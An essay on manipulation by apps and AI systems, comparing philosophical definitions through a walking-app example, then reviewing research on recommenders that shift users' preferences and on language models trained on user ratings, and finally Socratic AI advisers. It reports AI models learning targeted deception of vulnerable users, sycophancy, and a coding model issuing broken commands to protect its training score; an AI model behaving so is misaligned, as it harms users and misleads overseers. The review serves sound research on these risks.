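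Version A creates more trouble for Noggle's account. Mara had planned to walk, so if taking a taxi would be a lapse, the buried button helps to prevent a mistake. Sunstein's similar objection to Noggle is that manipulation can prevent mistakes, as when someone is manipulated into giving up smoking. Noggle could answer that a smoker who quits because someone has wildly exaggerated the risks has made a good decision on the basis of a mistaken belief. Sunstein accepts that if mistakes in the process of deciding count, his account and Noggle's may converge. But this answer doesn't help with Version A, because Mara doesn't see the button and may not form any mistaken belief.

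### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, people manipulate when they want to produce an effect and their reason for choosing a method is not that it would help the other person see what reasons there are. He originally called this careless influence, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he came to prefer "indifference" because manipulators often plan very carefully.

He suggests testing a design by asking whether its designers would still have used it if it didn't reveal any reasons to users. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends messages encouraging users to be mindful. The messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them just to keep people using the app, even without giving anyone a reason to be mindful, but not if the designers chose them to show users why meditation is worth doing.

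On this account, two companies could send Mara the same message and only one of them would be manipulating her. Version C is manipulative if the company uses the sleep comparison only because it gets people walking. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, accepts that this is true even if the message happens to show her a good reason. An honest attempt to explain something is not manipulative, even if it leaves her confused.

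The same paper applies the idea to companies that disclose how their algorithms work. More than 90% of American lenders use the FICO credit score, and the public can find out what goes into it. Wang argues that this openness can itself be manipulative, because people learn that the score rewards paying on time, come to see its standards as natural, and stop asking whether the system is fair, which benefits lenders. Klenk doubts that people would be better off if the rules were secret. But he agrees that disclosure can be manipulative if a company chooses how to disclose in order to make a good impression and doesn't care whether anyone learns from it.

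The obvious objection is that the account is far too broad. It counts much ordinary selling as manipulation, along with singing a baby to sleep. Klenk accepts this breadth because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents of young children are often entitled to use it. His position is consistent, but under it a company could admit to manipulating its users without admitting wrongdoing. Critics would need a further argument to show that the company had done something wrong.

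### Where the accounts disagree

The following table applies the four definitions to Mara's app.

| Version | Hidden influence | Disrespect for deliberation | Induced mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: buries the taxi button when she is tired | Yes, unless she knows the button moves and why | Probably | Only if it is meant to mislead her, for example about whether she can get a taxi | Yes |
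| B: sends a guilt message at her weakest moment | Yes, if the timing is secret | Yes | Yes, if it aims at excessive guilt | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| C: compares her sleep after walks and taxis | No, if nothing important is secret | No | No, if the comparison is fair | Only if chosen for its effect alone |
| D: asks about her plan | No, if nothing important is secret | No | No | Only if chosen for its effect alone |

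Suppose the app announces Version B: "We send guilt messages when you are tired, because that is when they work." Its influence is then no longer hidden, but this makes little difference to the other three accounts, because the message still plays on an emotion, exaggerates what is at stake, and does nothing to help Mara see her reasons.

Now suppose the app sends an accurate reminder that the evening will be dry, without revealing that it chose the moment because she had slept badly. Sunstein and Noggle would have little to object to, since the reminder informs her and causes no mistake. Klenk would ask why the company sent it. Susser and colleagues object to exploiting a weakness but not to correcting one, so they would have to decide whether the secret timing exploits her tiredness or helps her overcome it.

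The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests asking several questions instead of looking for one definition. According to Sunstein, these include whether the influence is hidden, whether it plays on psychological weaknesses, whether it undermines self-control, whether it fails to engage deliberation where it should, and whether the emotions it causes are appropriate. Version B does badly on most of these and Version A on some, though Version A may support Mara's self-control. Asking these questions seems to me more useful for judging a real product than reaching a single verdict, because the answers show what the designers would need to change.

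### Why manipulation is wrong

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two arguments that manipulation is wrong. His Kantian argument is that manipulators deprive people of agency and insult their dignity by treating them as "tools and fools", a phrase he quotes elsewhere from T. M. Wilkinson. His welfare argument is that manipulators replace people's choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. Mara's app, for example, has a record of her short night but may have none of her sore knee or the heavy bag she has to carry home.

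The welfare objection depends on whether the user or the system has better information. A steering system may have better information than Mara about how she sleeps after a walk. If such systems became very good at predicting what people would later be glad to have done, the welfare objection would weaken, at least for systems that served their users' interests. The Kantian objection would be as strong as before. Moving one button is a very small insult and moving a thousand might be a serious one, but the Kantian objection gives little idea of how much any particular case matters.

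Susser and colleagues think that manipulation's deepest harm is its threat to autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Mara might give in to one guilt message and still govern her life as well as before. The company would still have treated her badly, but critics would need further evidence, perhaps from months of such messages, to show that she had become less able to govern herself.

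### Harm in the process and in the outcome

The two objections correspond to two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in how the influence works, whatever its results. Outcome harm is a result that leaves the person worse off, such as lost money, poorer health, a false belief or a desire she wouldn't endorse.

Either can occur without the other. Version B may get Mara home in a good mood and help her sleep well, but it would still have shamed her into walking. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that systems with good aims, such as better health or learning, may still use manipulative means. Version C could give Mara accurate information for honest reasons and still lead her to walk home on an injured knee. A feed that plays on a teenager's insecurity and keeps her awake until three in the morning does both kinds of harm.

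A successful trial therefore can't show that a system is free of manipulation. Step counts don't measure how the system influenced people, and asking people whether they were glad they had walked would still mostly tell researchers about the outcome. To find process harm, someone has to examine the messages, what users knew about them, and why the system sent them.

Process harm isn't always decisive. Sunstein allows that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient who faces a serious health risk. The justification for using an app to manipulate Mara into walking more is much weaker, especially when Versions C and D are available.

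### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Philosophers developed these definitions mainly with human manipulators in mind. Susser and colleagues require intention, as does Sunstein's final definition, while Noggle and Klenk refer to what the manipulator is trying to do. Suppose that nobody at the company decided to shame Mara, but a learning algorithm sent her the guilt message from a bank of several hundred because similar messages had got tired people walking.

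One answer is to look at the people behind the software. Someone wrote the guilt message, someone put it in the bank, and someone made steps the reward. Klenk takes this approach to recommender systems, arguing that people use them manipulatively when they set them to show whatever holds attention. The approach works less well if a generative model writes the messages itself. Klenk points out that influence may then arise from an interaction without any identifiable human intention that explains it. The company may have intended only for Mara to walk more.

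Another answer is to treat the software as the manipulator, but the accounts then give odd results. An algorithm that never reveals why it sent a message need not be trying to hide the reason. *Interpersonal Manipulation* sets out a different question for Noggle's account, which is whether manipulators must aim at a faulty state of mind as such or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. An algorithm rewarded for the steps people take aims at neither. The algorithm in the ADAPT trial is rewarded for how people feel about being active, so it does aim at a state of mind. On the second reading, it could manipulate someone if the feeling it produced were unwarranted.

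In an earlier paper, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. It is harder to say that language models lack this understanding, since they can discuss both at length, although it is unclear whether they aim to reveal reasons to anyone. The description still fits an algorithm that only maximises a user's step count.

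*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a third option, which is to ask whether the influence was accidental instead of whether anyone intended it. If a sudden shower sends Mara looking for a taxi, that influence is accidental. The guilt message's influence is not, because the system sent it based on the effects such messages had before. I think this option suits learning systems best, but it only rules out accidents, so it still has to be combined with an account of which non-accidental influences are manipulative.

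Klenk's test can do that job if one checks whether anything in the reward depends on people seeing good reasons to act. If the reward counts only steps, nothing in it does, so even the sleep comparison and the question about Mara's plan count as manipulative when the algorithm picks them. That seems too harsh if the company lets the algorithm choose only among messages that people selected for giving reasons or inviting reflection, even though the algorithm would still be choosing for effect.

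## The case that systems learn to manipulate without anyone intending it

Some computer scientists argue that a learning algorithm may end up shaming Mara because of how it is rewarded, even if everyone at the company means well.

### Why a learning system would choose guilt

On evenings when Mara is tired, the algorithm can send the guilt message, the facts about her sleep or the question about her plan. It gets a reward of 1 if she walks home and 0 if she takes a taxi. Suppose the guilt message gets her to walk on 40 tired evenings out of 100, the facts on 30 and the question on 28. Their expected rewards, meaning the average each would earn over many evenings, are then 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28. The algorithm tries each message for a while to estimate these averages, then sends the guilt message almost every time.

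A walk earns a reward of 1 whether Mara took it because she had seen that walking helps her sleep or because she felt ashamed. The algorithm doesn't need a concept of guilt, and it would select the same message if the messages were identified only by number.

An app would need years of data from Mara's evenings alone to detect a gap of ten walks in a hundred with any confidence. With 10,000 users, it could pool their responses and find the gap in a night or two.

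The company could penalise the algorithm for using guilt. Any penalty above 0.10 per message would make the factual message the better choice. But someone would have to recognise which messages work through guilt and decide how bad that is. Step counts don't help with either. If a language model wrote new messages every day, someone would have to keep checking them.

### Changing what people want

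Mara's tastes stay the same in that example, but a system that plans ahead may also earn more by changing them. Researchers call this an induced preference shift, a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system meant to serve those wants.

Imagine a video feed that can show one of two items in each round. Item A earns a reward of 0.6 every time and leaves the viewer's taste alone. Item B earns only 0.5 the first time, because the viewer doesn't much like it, but watching it changes the viewer's taste, and after that it earns 0.9 a round. Over ten rounds the totals are:

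- A: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
- B: 0.5 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.6

A system that optimises for only the next round picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. One that optimises for just two rounds does better with B, by 1.4 to 1.2. Even the short-sighted system can change the viewer's taste if it ever shows B as an experiment. B then becomes the better choice in every later round, and the system keeps showing it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the problem formally in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. It can get a click, as the designers intended, or it can change the user's opinions and so make later clicks more likely. They call user tampering "learnable" if a system could get more reward by changing opinions. In their definition, the system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would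 not have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

The system never observes those opinions. In one of their examples, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The students' records are identical, just as Mara's guilty walks look identical to her willing ones, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

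Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation in which an algorithm recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Simulated users with a political leaning became more partisan when they saw content from the other side. With left-wing users, the algorithm spent about a quarter of the session identifying their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which moved them further left, and in the second half of the session it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they liked because it couldn't change their views.

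The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use a polarising effect if there is one. It is not evidence of how easily real people polarise, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into it. A much cruder method, recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking to whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. The algorithm therefore gained very little by tampering, yet it settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it.

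### Penalising the shift

One possible remedy is to model the user's tastes and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user then does nothing to increase the system's reward. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting a feed made for her old tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to allow for this kind of change. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose. Before anyone uses a new recommender, the model predicts how it would change people's tastes. They then compare the predicted tastes with the tastes people started with and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender gets a higher reward if its choices would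 also have pleased people with those other tastes.

The table shows how much simulated users engaged with each recommender's choices, and how much they would have engaged if their tastes had been different.

| Recommender | With their current tastes | With their initial tastes | With the tastes they would have had under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
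| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but with content that its users would have found worthless at the start. The penalty largely solved this problem. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though a company that sells advertising might not. The penalised recommender got only about 8% less engagement than the short-sighted one. All these figures come from a setting that the researchers chose because changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender.

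### Which preferences count?

Random recommendations are an odd stand-in for what people would naturally come to like. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what the absence of a recommender would mean. It could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each would leave people with different tastes. Some people might also drift towards extreme views on their own, and it isn't obvious that a recommender should preserve that drift.

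*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough treatment of this difficulty. Designers usually assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences, which a single reward function can represent. In this paper, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then be good or bad depending on which version of the person judges it.

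Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, it breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind and no way back from the new one. If changing the person gives the system a higher long-run average reward than it could get otherwise, every best strategy changes the person, provided the system looks far enough ahead. The video feed meets this condition, since the system gets a reward of 0.9 a round after the viewer changes and 0.6 without the change.

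They then compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences the system should serve, and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or forbids too much. For example, if the system serves a person's initial preferences and Bob already believes in conspiracies when he first uses it, it will act to keep him believing in them. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

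Serving the preferences people end up with is worse, because Bob ends up approving of what happened to him. Designers could instead privilege one set of preferences, such as those Bob would have without his biases, but they would have to decide which set. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out any action.

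Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe desirable influence. Item B could be a conspiracy video or someone's first opera. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it provides no neutral baseline, and designers have to judge which changes are good for people. This isn't a reason to forbid all influence, because a maths tutor that never changed its pupils' beliefs would be useless.

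The 2023 paper suggests asking users. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take that into account when ranking posts, then ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. The first question seems more useful, because Bob would say he approves of how he has changed. But a platform that makes money from people's time may not want to act on the answer.

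### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A system can manipulate people without changing their tastes, as the guilt message does. Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out four dimensions that a definition of manipulation by AI might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward in training. Mara's algorithm has an incentive to use guilt, because guilt earns 0.40 and the facts earn 0.30. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a system may have too little data to discover it. Systems can also manipulate without an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training text.

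Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can make sense of its behaviour as planning or reasoning towards some objective. They stress that this doesn't excuse the designers. Mara's algorithm arguably intends her to walk, because it has alternatives, predicts how each will affect her and picks the one with the best result. It is harder to say that the algorithm intends her to feel guilty.

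Like Susser and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, influence that people know about is persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't. That would make an openly announced guilt message coercion, which seems wrong when Mara can still take a taxi at the usual price.

Of the four dimensions, people care most about harm, but measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which brings back the baseline problem. Incentives are probably the most useful dimension for designers, who can often examine them before anyone uses the product.

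### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot users often rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can use these ratings as a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of where this might lead. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, then trained the model towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked.

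The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. In the second, users asked an assistant to book something, and the booking tool had a failure the users couldn't see. In the third, users wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to take drugs, and the booking assistant either claimed to have made the booking or tried to talk people out of the trip.

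At first every simulated user gave good ratings to such replies. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting they were easily convinced. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. It did no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and a company that checked only average behaviour would have missed the problem.

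The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples barely changed the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying but put more effort into discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

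Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they had no real users. Something similar but milder happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The model began to flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate. But users in a small trial had liked the update, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off.

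Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

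This doesn't show that Claude learned the behaviour from ratings, but it suggests that training on ratings alone would encourage it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind used to score replies during training. It sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Some companies already train on users' responses almost continuously. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. The model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, which protected its score because Cursor was leaving such cases out of the training data. It also began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky changes to their code, since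 it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both behaviours and corrected the reward.

Neither trick changed what anyone believed or wanted. But the clarifying questions give grounds for caution about the question in Mara's app, because a system may learn to ask questions for reasons unrelated to helping anyone think.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, which people can run, but less so for relationship advice, where the high ratings in Sharma's data suggest the opposite. Enthusiasm for the method is still growing. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for assistants that keep learning from their users' conversations and predicts major gains.

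### Experiments on feeds

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender, already in use, that learns directly from how its users respond. In live tests, this increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% when the system learned from a model that scored its recommendations. The developers argue that these responses directly reflect users' real preferences, so the system has less opportunity to game its reward. That may be true as long as preferences don't change. In the feed with items A and B, the system's reward would also rise if it changed the viewer's taste, and its developers could easily mistake this for better service.

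*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on whether a real feed changes people's opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the two parties didn't measurably change.

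People who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no comparable change in their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. This might also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no political effects.

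The experiment shows that a feed can shift people's opinions and that turning off the algorithm may not shift them back. Researchers looking for a baseline therefore can't use a chronological feed to find out what people would have thought if they had never used the algorithm. But the experiment can't show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to make people easier to engage later. The shift could be a by-product of ranking posts for engagement now, or of some other choice the company made.

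Other designers have tried to move opinion in a direction they consider good. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings of posts on 9,386 social media users. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase people's knowledge of the news. The experiment found that new rankings could reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement, which is more encouraging than the 30% loss in the simulation. The designers decided that polarisation was bad and ranked posts accordingly, without waiting for a neutral baseline. They stated that decision openly, so other people can argue with it.

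### Do short horizons prevent the problem?

A sceptic can reply that the theory is mostly about systems that plan far ahead, and that many deployed systems don't. A simple recommender predicts only the next click. Cursor's model usually gets its feedback within an hour. Even the models that Williams and colleagues trained maximised ratings over only one or two steps, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models behaved no worse. A system that looks only one round ahead would not choose item B, because its first result is poor.

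This is a good reply to the claim that systems will set out to change people's tastes, but it doesn't address the use of guilt. Mara's algorithm chose the guilt message based on one evening at a time. A short horizon could even make matters worse. If guilt caused people to delete the app after a month, an algorithm would learn to avoid it if it counted the whole year's walks, but not if it counted only tonight's. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same point about clickbait, which gets more clicks today but erodes users' trust in the platform. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence and more rounds in which to benefit from them, so no single length prevents every kind of manipulation.

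OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the updated model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says OpenAI will give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people get tired of, but it may also reward a model for making people easier to satisfy.

Companies also have longer horizons than their algorithms. They retrain their systems, compare versions and keep the ones that make the most money. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that this process can favour manipulative strategies that pay off slowly, even if each version is optimised only for the next click. A version that happened to show people item B would do better over a year than one that always showed item A, and the company might keep it without knowing why it did better.

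None of these studies showed a deployed system changing people's tastes to gain later reward. A direct test would be to train two versions of one recommender that differ only in how far into the future they optimise for reward, and then compare how their users' tastes change. Outside researchers would need access to the platform's models and data to do this, and the companies that hold them have little reason to publish an unfavourable result.

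## The case for improving people's reasoning instead

An algorithm rewarded for what people do may learn to use guilt because guilt works. An alternative is to use AI to make people better at deciding, and then leave them to act, instead of targeting their behaviour. Lara argues for this in a debate about moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better, but much of the argument applies to an app like Mara's.

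### What Lara finds missing in other designs

The most direct form of moral enhancement would be to let a machine decide. James Gips suggested that because machines don't get tired or favour their own group, they could correct or override human decisions. Eric Dietrich went further by proposing that moral robots replace humanity. Lara objects that people who merely obey a machine are passive, and that their reasons for behaving well come from outside them.

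Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, add that people don't agree on which moral theory such a machine should follow. In one experiment, more than two million people were asked what a driverless car should do in a dilemma, and their answers varied a lot between cultures. A machine that made everyone's decisions would also stop moral views from changing. If people had built one in the nineteenth century, it might have preserved that century's views on slavery and women. Lara and Deckers also doubt that any computer could be a moral agent, because computers lack emotional sensitivity. Other philosophers dispute this, but the case against obeying a machine doesn't depend on it, since even a machine that was always right would leave people with no practice in moral reasoning.

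Users can ignore a nudging assistant, but for Lara, whether that is enough to protect their autonomy depends on the nudge. Borenstein and Arkin's Rawlsian robot would get its owner to comply quickly with the designer's values, and the owner might never examine them. Lara is more favourable to Michał Klincewicz's proposal for robots that encourage Stoic habits, such as not worrying about things one can't control, because these habits might remove emotional obstacles to clear thinking.

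Lara, whose full surname is Lara Sánchez, later became more critical of the Stoic robots. Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López (2024), in *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy*, point out that Stoicism is itself a particular view of the good life, and that calmer, more content people don't necessarily make better moral decisions. This change of mind suggests that it is hard to help people reason without favouring one view of how to live.

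Other designs apply the user's own values. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen propose a system that recommends what to do based on how users rank values from a list. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu would let users choose a version of an AI adviser, perhaps one designed by Catholic experts. The chosen version would work out what a fully informed, impartial and consistent observer with that outlook would decide.

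Lara accepts that these advisers respect autonomy more than the other designs do, but thinks they leave out the user's own reasoning. Suppose a user ranks honesty above loyalty, and the adviser tells her to report a colleague who has faked his expenses. She can take this advice without understanding how it follows from her ranking, and if the adviser stopped working, she would decide no better than she did before using it. She is also unlikely to change the ranking. People are reluctant to revise their values, and may be even more so when a machine they consider reliable bases its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledge that their system might encourage deference more than reflection.

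### The Socratic assistant

A Socratic assistant helps people reason by asking questions and checking their arguments, without supplying the verdict. In the version that Lara and Deckers propose, users begin by giving their own answer to a moral problem. The assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and users either defend the answer or revise it. It applies several standards:

- **Facts.** It points out when a judgement rests on a claim that the evidence contradicts.
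- **Clarity.** It asks what users mean by words such as "person" or "guilt", which have several meanings.
- **Logic.** It shows where an argument fails, for instance by naming a common fallacy, and where two judgements conflict.
- **Ethical plausibility.** It explains what the main moral theories say about the issue, and warns users when their view is a long way from common sense.
- **Awareness of bias and other limits.** It monitors users and their surroundings, and tells them when hunger, lack of sleep, noise or heat may be affecting their judgement.

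Once users have decided, it can also advise them on how to carry out the decision.

If Mara said that she must report her colleague because lying is always wrong, the Socratic assistant might ask how that fits with the lie she told last week to spare a friend's feelings. It might ask how she knows that the expenses were fake. It could also mention that she had slept for only five hours, so that she can put off the decision. The manipulative version of her app uses the same information to choose when to make her feel guilty.

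Lara adds virtual reality to the design so that users can see a situation from another person's position and understand what that person thinks and feels. This understanding doesn't require wanting to help. Lara also rules out giving the assistant a human or animal form, or having it imitate the user's moods, because users who grow attached to it could become dependent or easy to manipulate. In the earlier paper, Lara and Deckers had instead suggested matching the user's personality and emotional state to win trust. The later position looks wiser after ChatGPT's episode of flattery in 2025.

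In 2021 Lara thought that a human teacher would still be much better at conversation. Language models have since removed most of that disadvantage.

### Advice that inspires and advice that commands

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains why an assistant might hold back its verdict. It distinguishes two ways of learning from someone. If a friend tells you it is raining and you take his word for it, you defer to him. If he points at the window and you look for yourself, he has inspired you to find out. You learn the same fact either way, but your knowledge depends on his being trustworthy only if you defer to him.

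Deference is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but Landes and colleagues think it is a poor way to learn morality. People who understand why it is wrong to steal from a friend can apply the reason to a new case, which people who know only the rule may be unable to do. Communities also need their members to question moral authorities, who may be wrong. And moral character takes practice, as McCord said choosing does.

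They conclude that moral advisers should be inspiration machines rather than authority machines. The difference does not depend only on grammar. The question "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, while a flat statement that steak is the right choice because it will give you the most pleasure can start someone thinking if they treat it as a claim to examine.

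The criticism of advisers that apply the user's values is strong against a system that gives only a recommendation, but weaker against a language model, which can easily set out its reasons and the best objections to them. Mara might learn more from a verdict with a good argument attached than from a string of questions. But she might skip the argument. Landes and colleagues mention lawyers who filed briefs written by a chatbot without checking them.

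An inspiration machine therefore needs users to take it seriously without obeying it. Landes and colleagues think the Socratic assistant is most likely to achieve this, though they admit that it conflicts with people's expectation that software will make life easier.

### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus arrives at a similar proposal from a worry about complexity. Modern life gives people more choices than they can think through, and AI will add to them. People who face these choices without help may lose agency, the ability to act effectively, especially if their competitors use AI. But people who rely on AI to frame their choices, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life", may lose autonomy, because their priorities will increasingly come from whoever designed the AI.

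His solution depends on the idea that a question from outside can change your mind without taking the judgement away from you. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone then asks you about a man who looks at his watch at noon and believes it is noon because the watch shows noon, without realising that it has stopped. His belief is true, and he has a good reason for it, but most people deny that he knows the time. If you now give up your definition, you do so by your own judgement, even though someone else asked the question.

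Koralus describes the goal as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in this state if you would keep it, by your own standards, whichever relevant questions you considered next. You don't have to consider them all. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't need to ask whether there is a better dinner with nicer friends elsewhere. And if you have stocked your fridge carefully, you can eat whatever is in it without much thought, because you would probably have made the same choice after reflection.

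An AI agent that served this goal would need several features:

- It helps users reach judgements that would survive questioning, with as little mental effort as possible.
- It draws its questions from communities of inquiry that the user chooses to join, and updates them as those communities learn.
- It is private enough to protect freedom of thought, so that users don't censor themselves while deliberating.
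- It resists attempts by outsiders to impersonate it or insert instructions.
- Users own and control it, so no company or government can change it without their permission.
- It can learn from users and other AI systems where users allow this, and people can replace its parts or switch to a competitor.

Koralus admits that all this would be hard to build. The ownership requirement alone would exclude most of today's popular assistants, because the companies that run them can change the underlying model whenever they like.

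### Choosing the question is a way of steering

The obvious objection is that whoever picks the questions influences the answers. Koralus himself gives an example. A hurried customer is about to order fish and vegetables, the meal he would choose on reflection, when the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area. He worries about missing out and orders the popular dish instead.

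Some of the questions that Lara and Deckers suggest have the same problem. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" passes judgement in the form of a question, and "Do you know that this is not a common value?" pressures people to conform. Their standard of consistency isn't neutral either. If someone justifies one action by the happiness of everyone affected and another by respect for persons, they want the assistant to ask for a higher principle that reconciles the two. But some philosophers, such as W. D. Ross, think that there are several basic duties and no master principle to rank them, so the assistant would be pressing them to give up their theory.

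Lara also considers the opposite complaint, that an assistant with no moral views would only train people to argue better for whatever they already believe, as the sophists of ancient Greece supposedly did. Lara replies that many moral positions fail when tested for consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. That is true of much casual prejudice, but a clear-headed egoist who had the facts right might pass all three tests. Lara accepts that several incompatible moral views will pass and regards this pluralism as good for autonomy. The assistant can therefore ensure that users have thought their views through, but not that those views are good.

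Koralus models the assistant on a good philosophy tutor and doesn't aim for neutrality. The tutor's opinions influence which questions the student has to face, but the student can answer them differently and end up disagreeing without either of them having failed. Koralus also insists that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, because otherwise it might choose questions that serve some other purpose. This is more convincing than Lara's neutrality, because Koralus admits that someone has to decide which questions matter. But if users choose the communities that supply the questions, a conspiracy theorist can choose one that never asks him anything awkward.

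In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Gabriels and Volkman suggest using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. Someone would still have to choose the traditions, but users could compare the interlocutors' questions and notice what each left out.

### From better judgement to better action

Lara and Deckers concede that their assistant won't suddenly make people good. It corrects errors of thought, but someone who judges correctly may still be too angry or weak-willed to act on that judgment. They reply that a good argument can change how people feel, and that people are more likely to act on a conclusion they reached themselves. Both claims are plausible, but Lara and Deckers don't measure how often either holds. Lara also expects that only people who already value self-examination will put up with so much questioning, so the assistant probably won't help many of the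 people who need it most.

Lara holds that autonomy requires self-control as well as reflective endorsement, but the Socratic assistant helps much more with endorsement than with self-control. Mara already endorses her plan to walk home, and she isn't making a mistake in logic when she takes a taxi on a Thursday.

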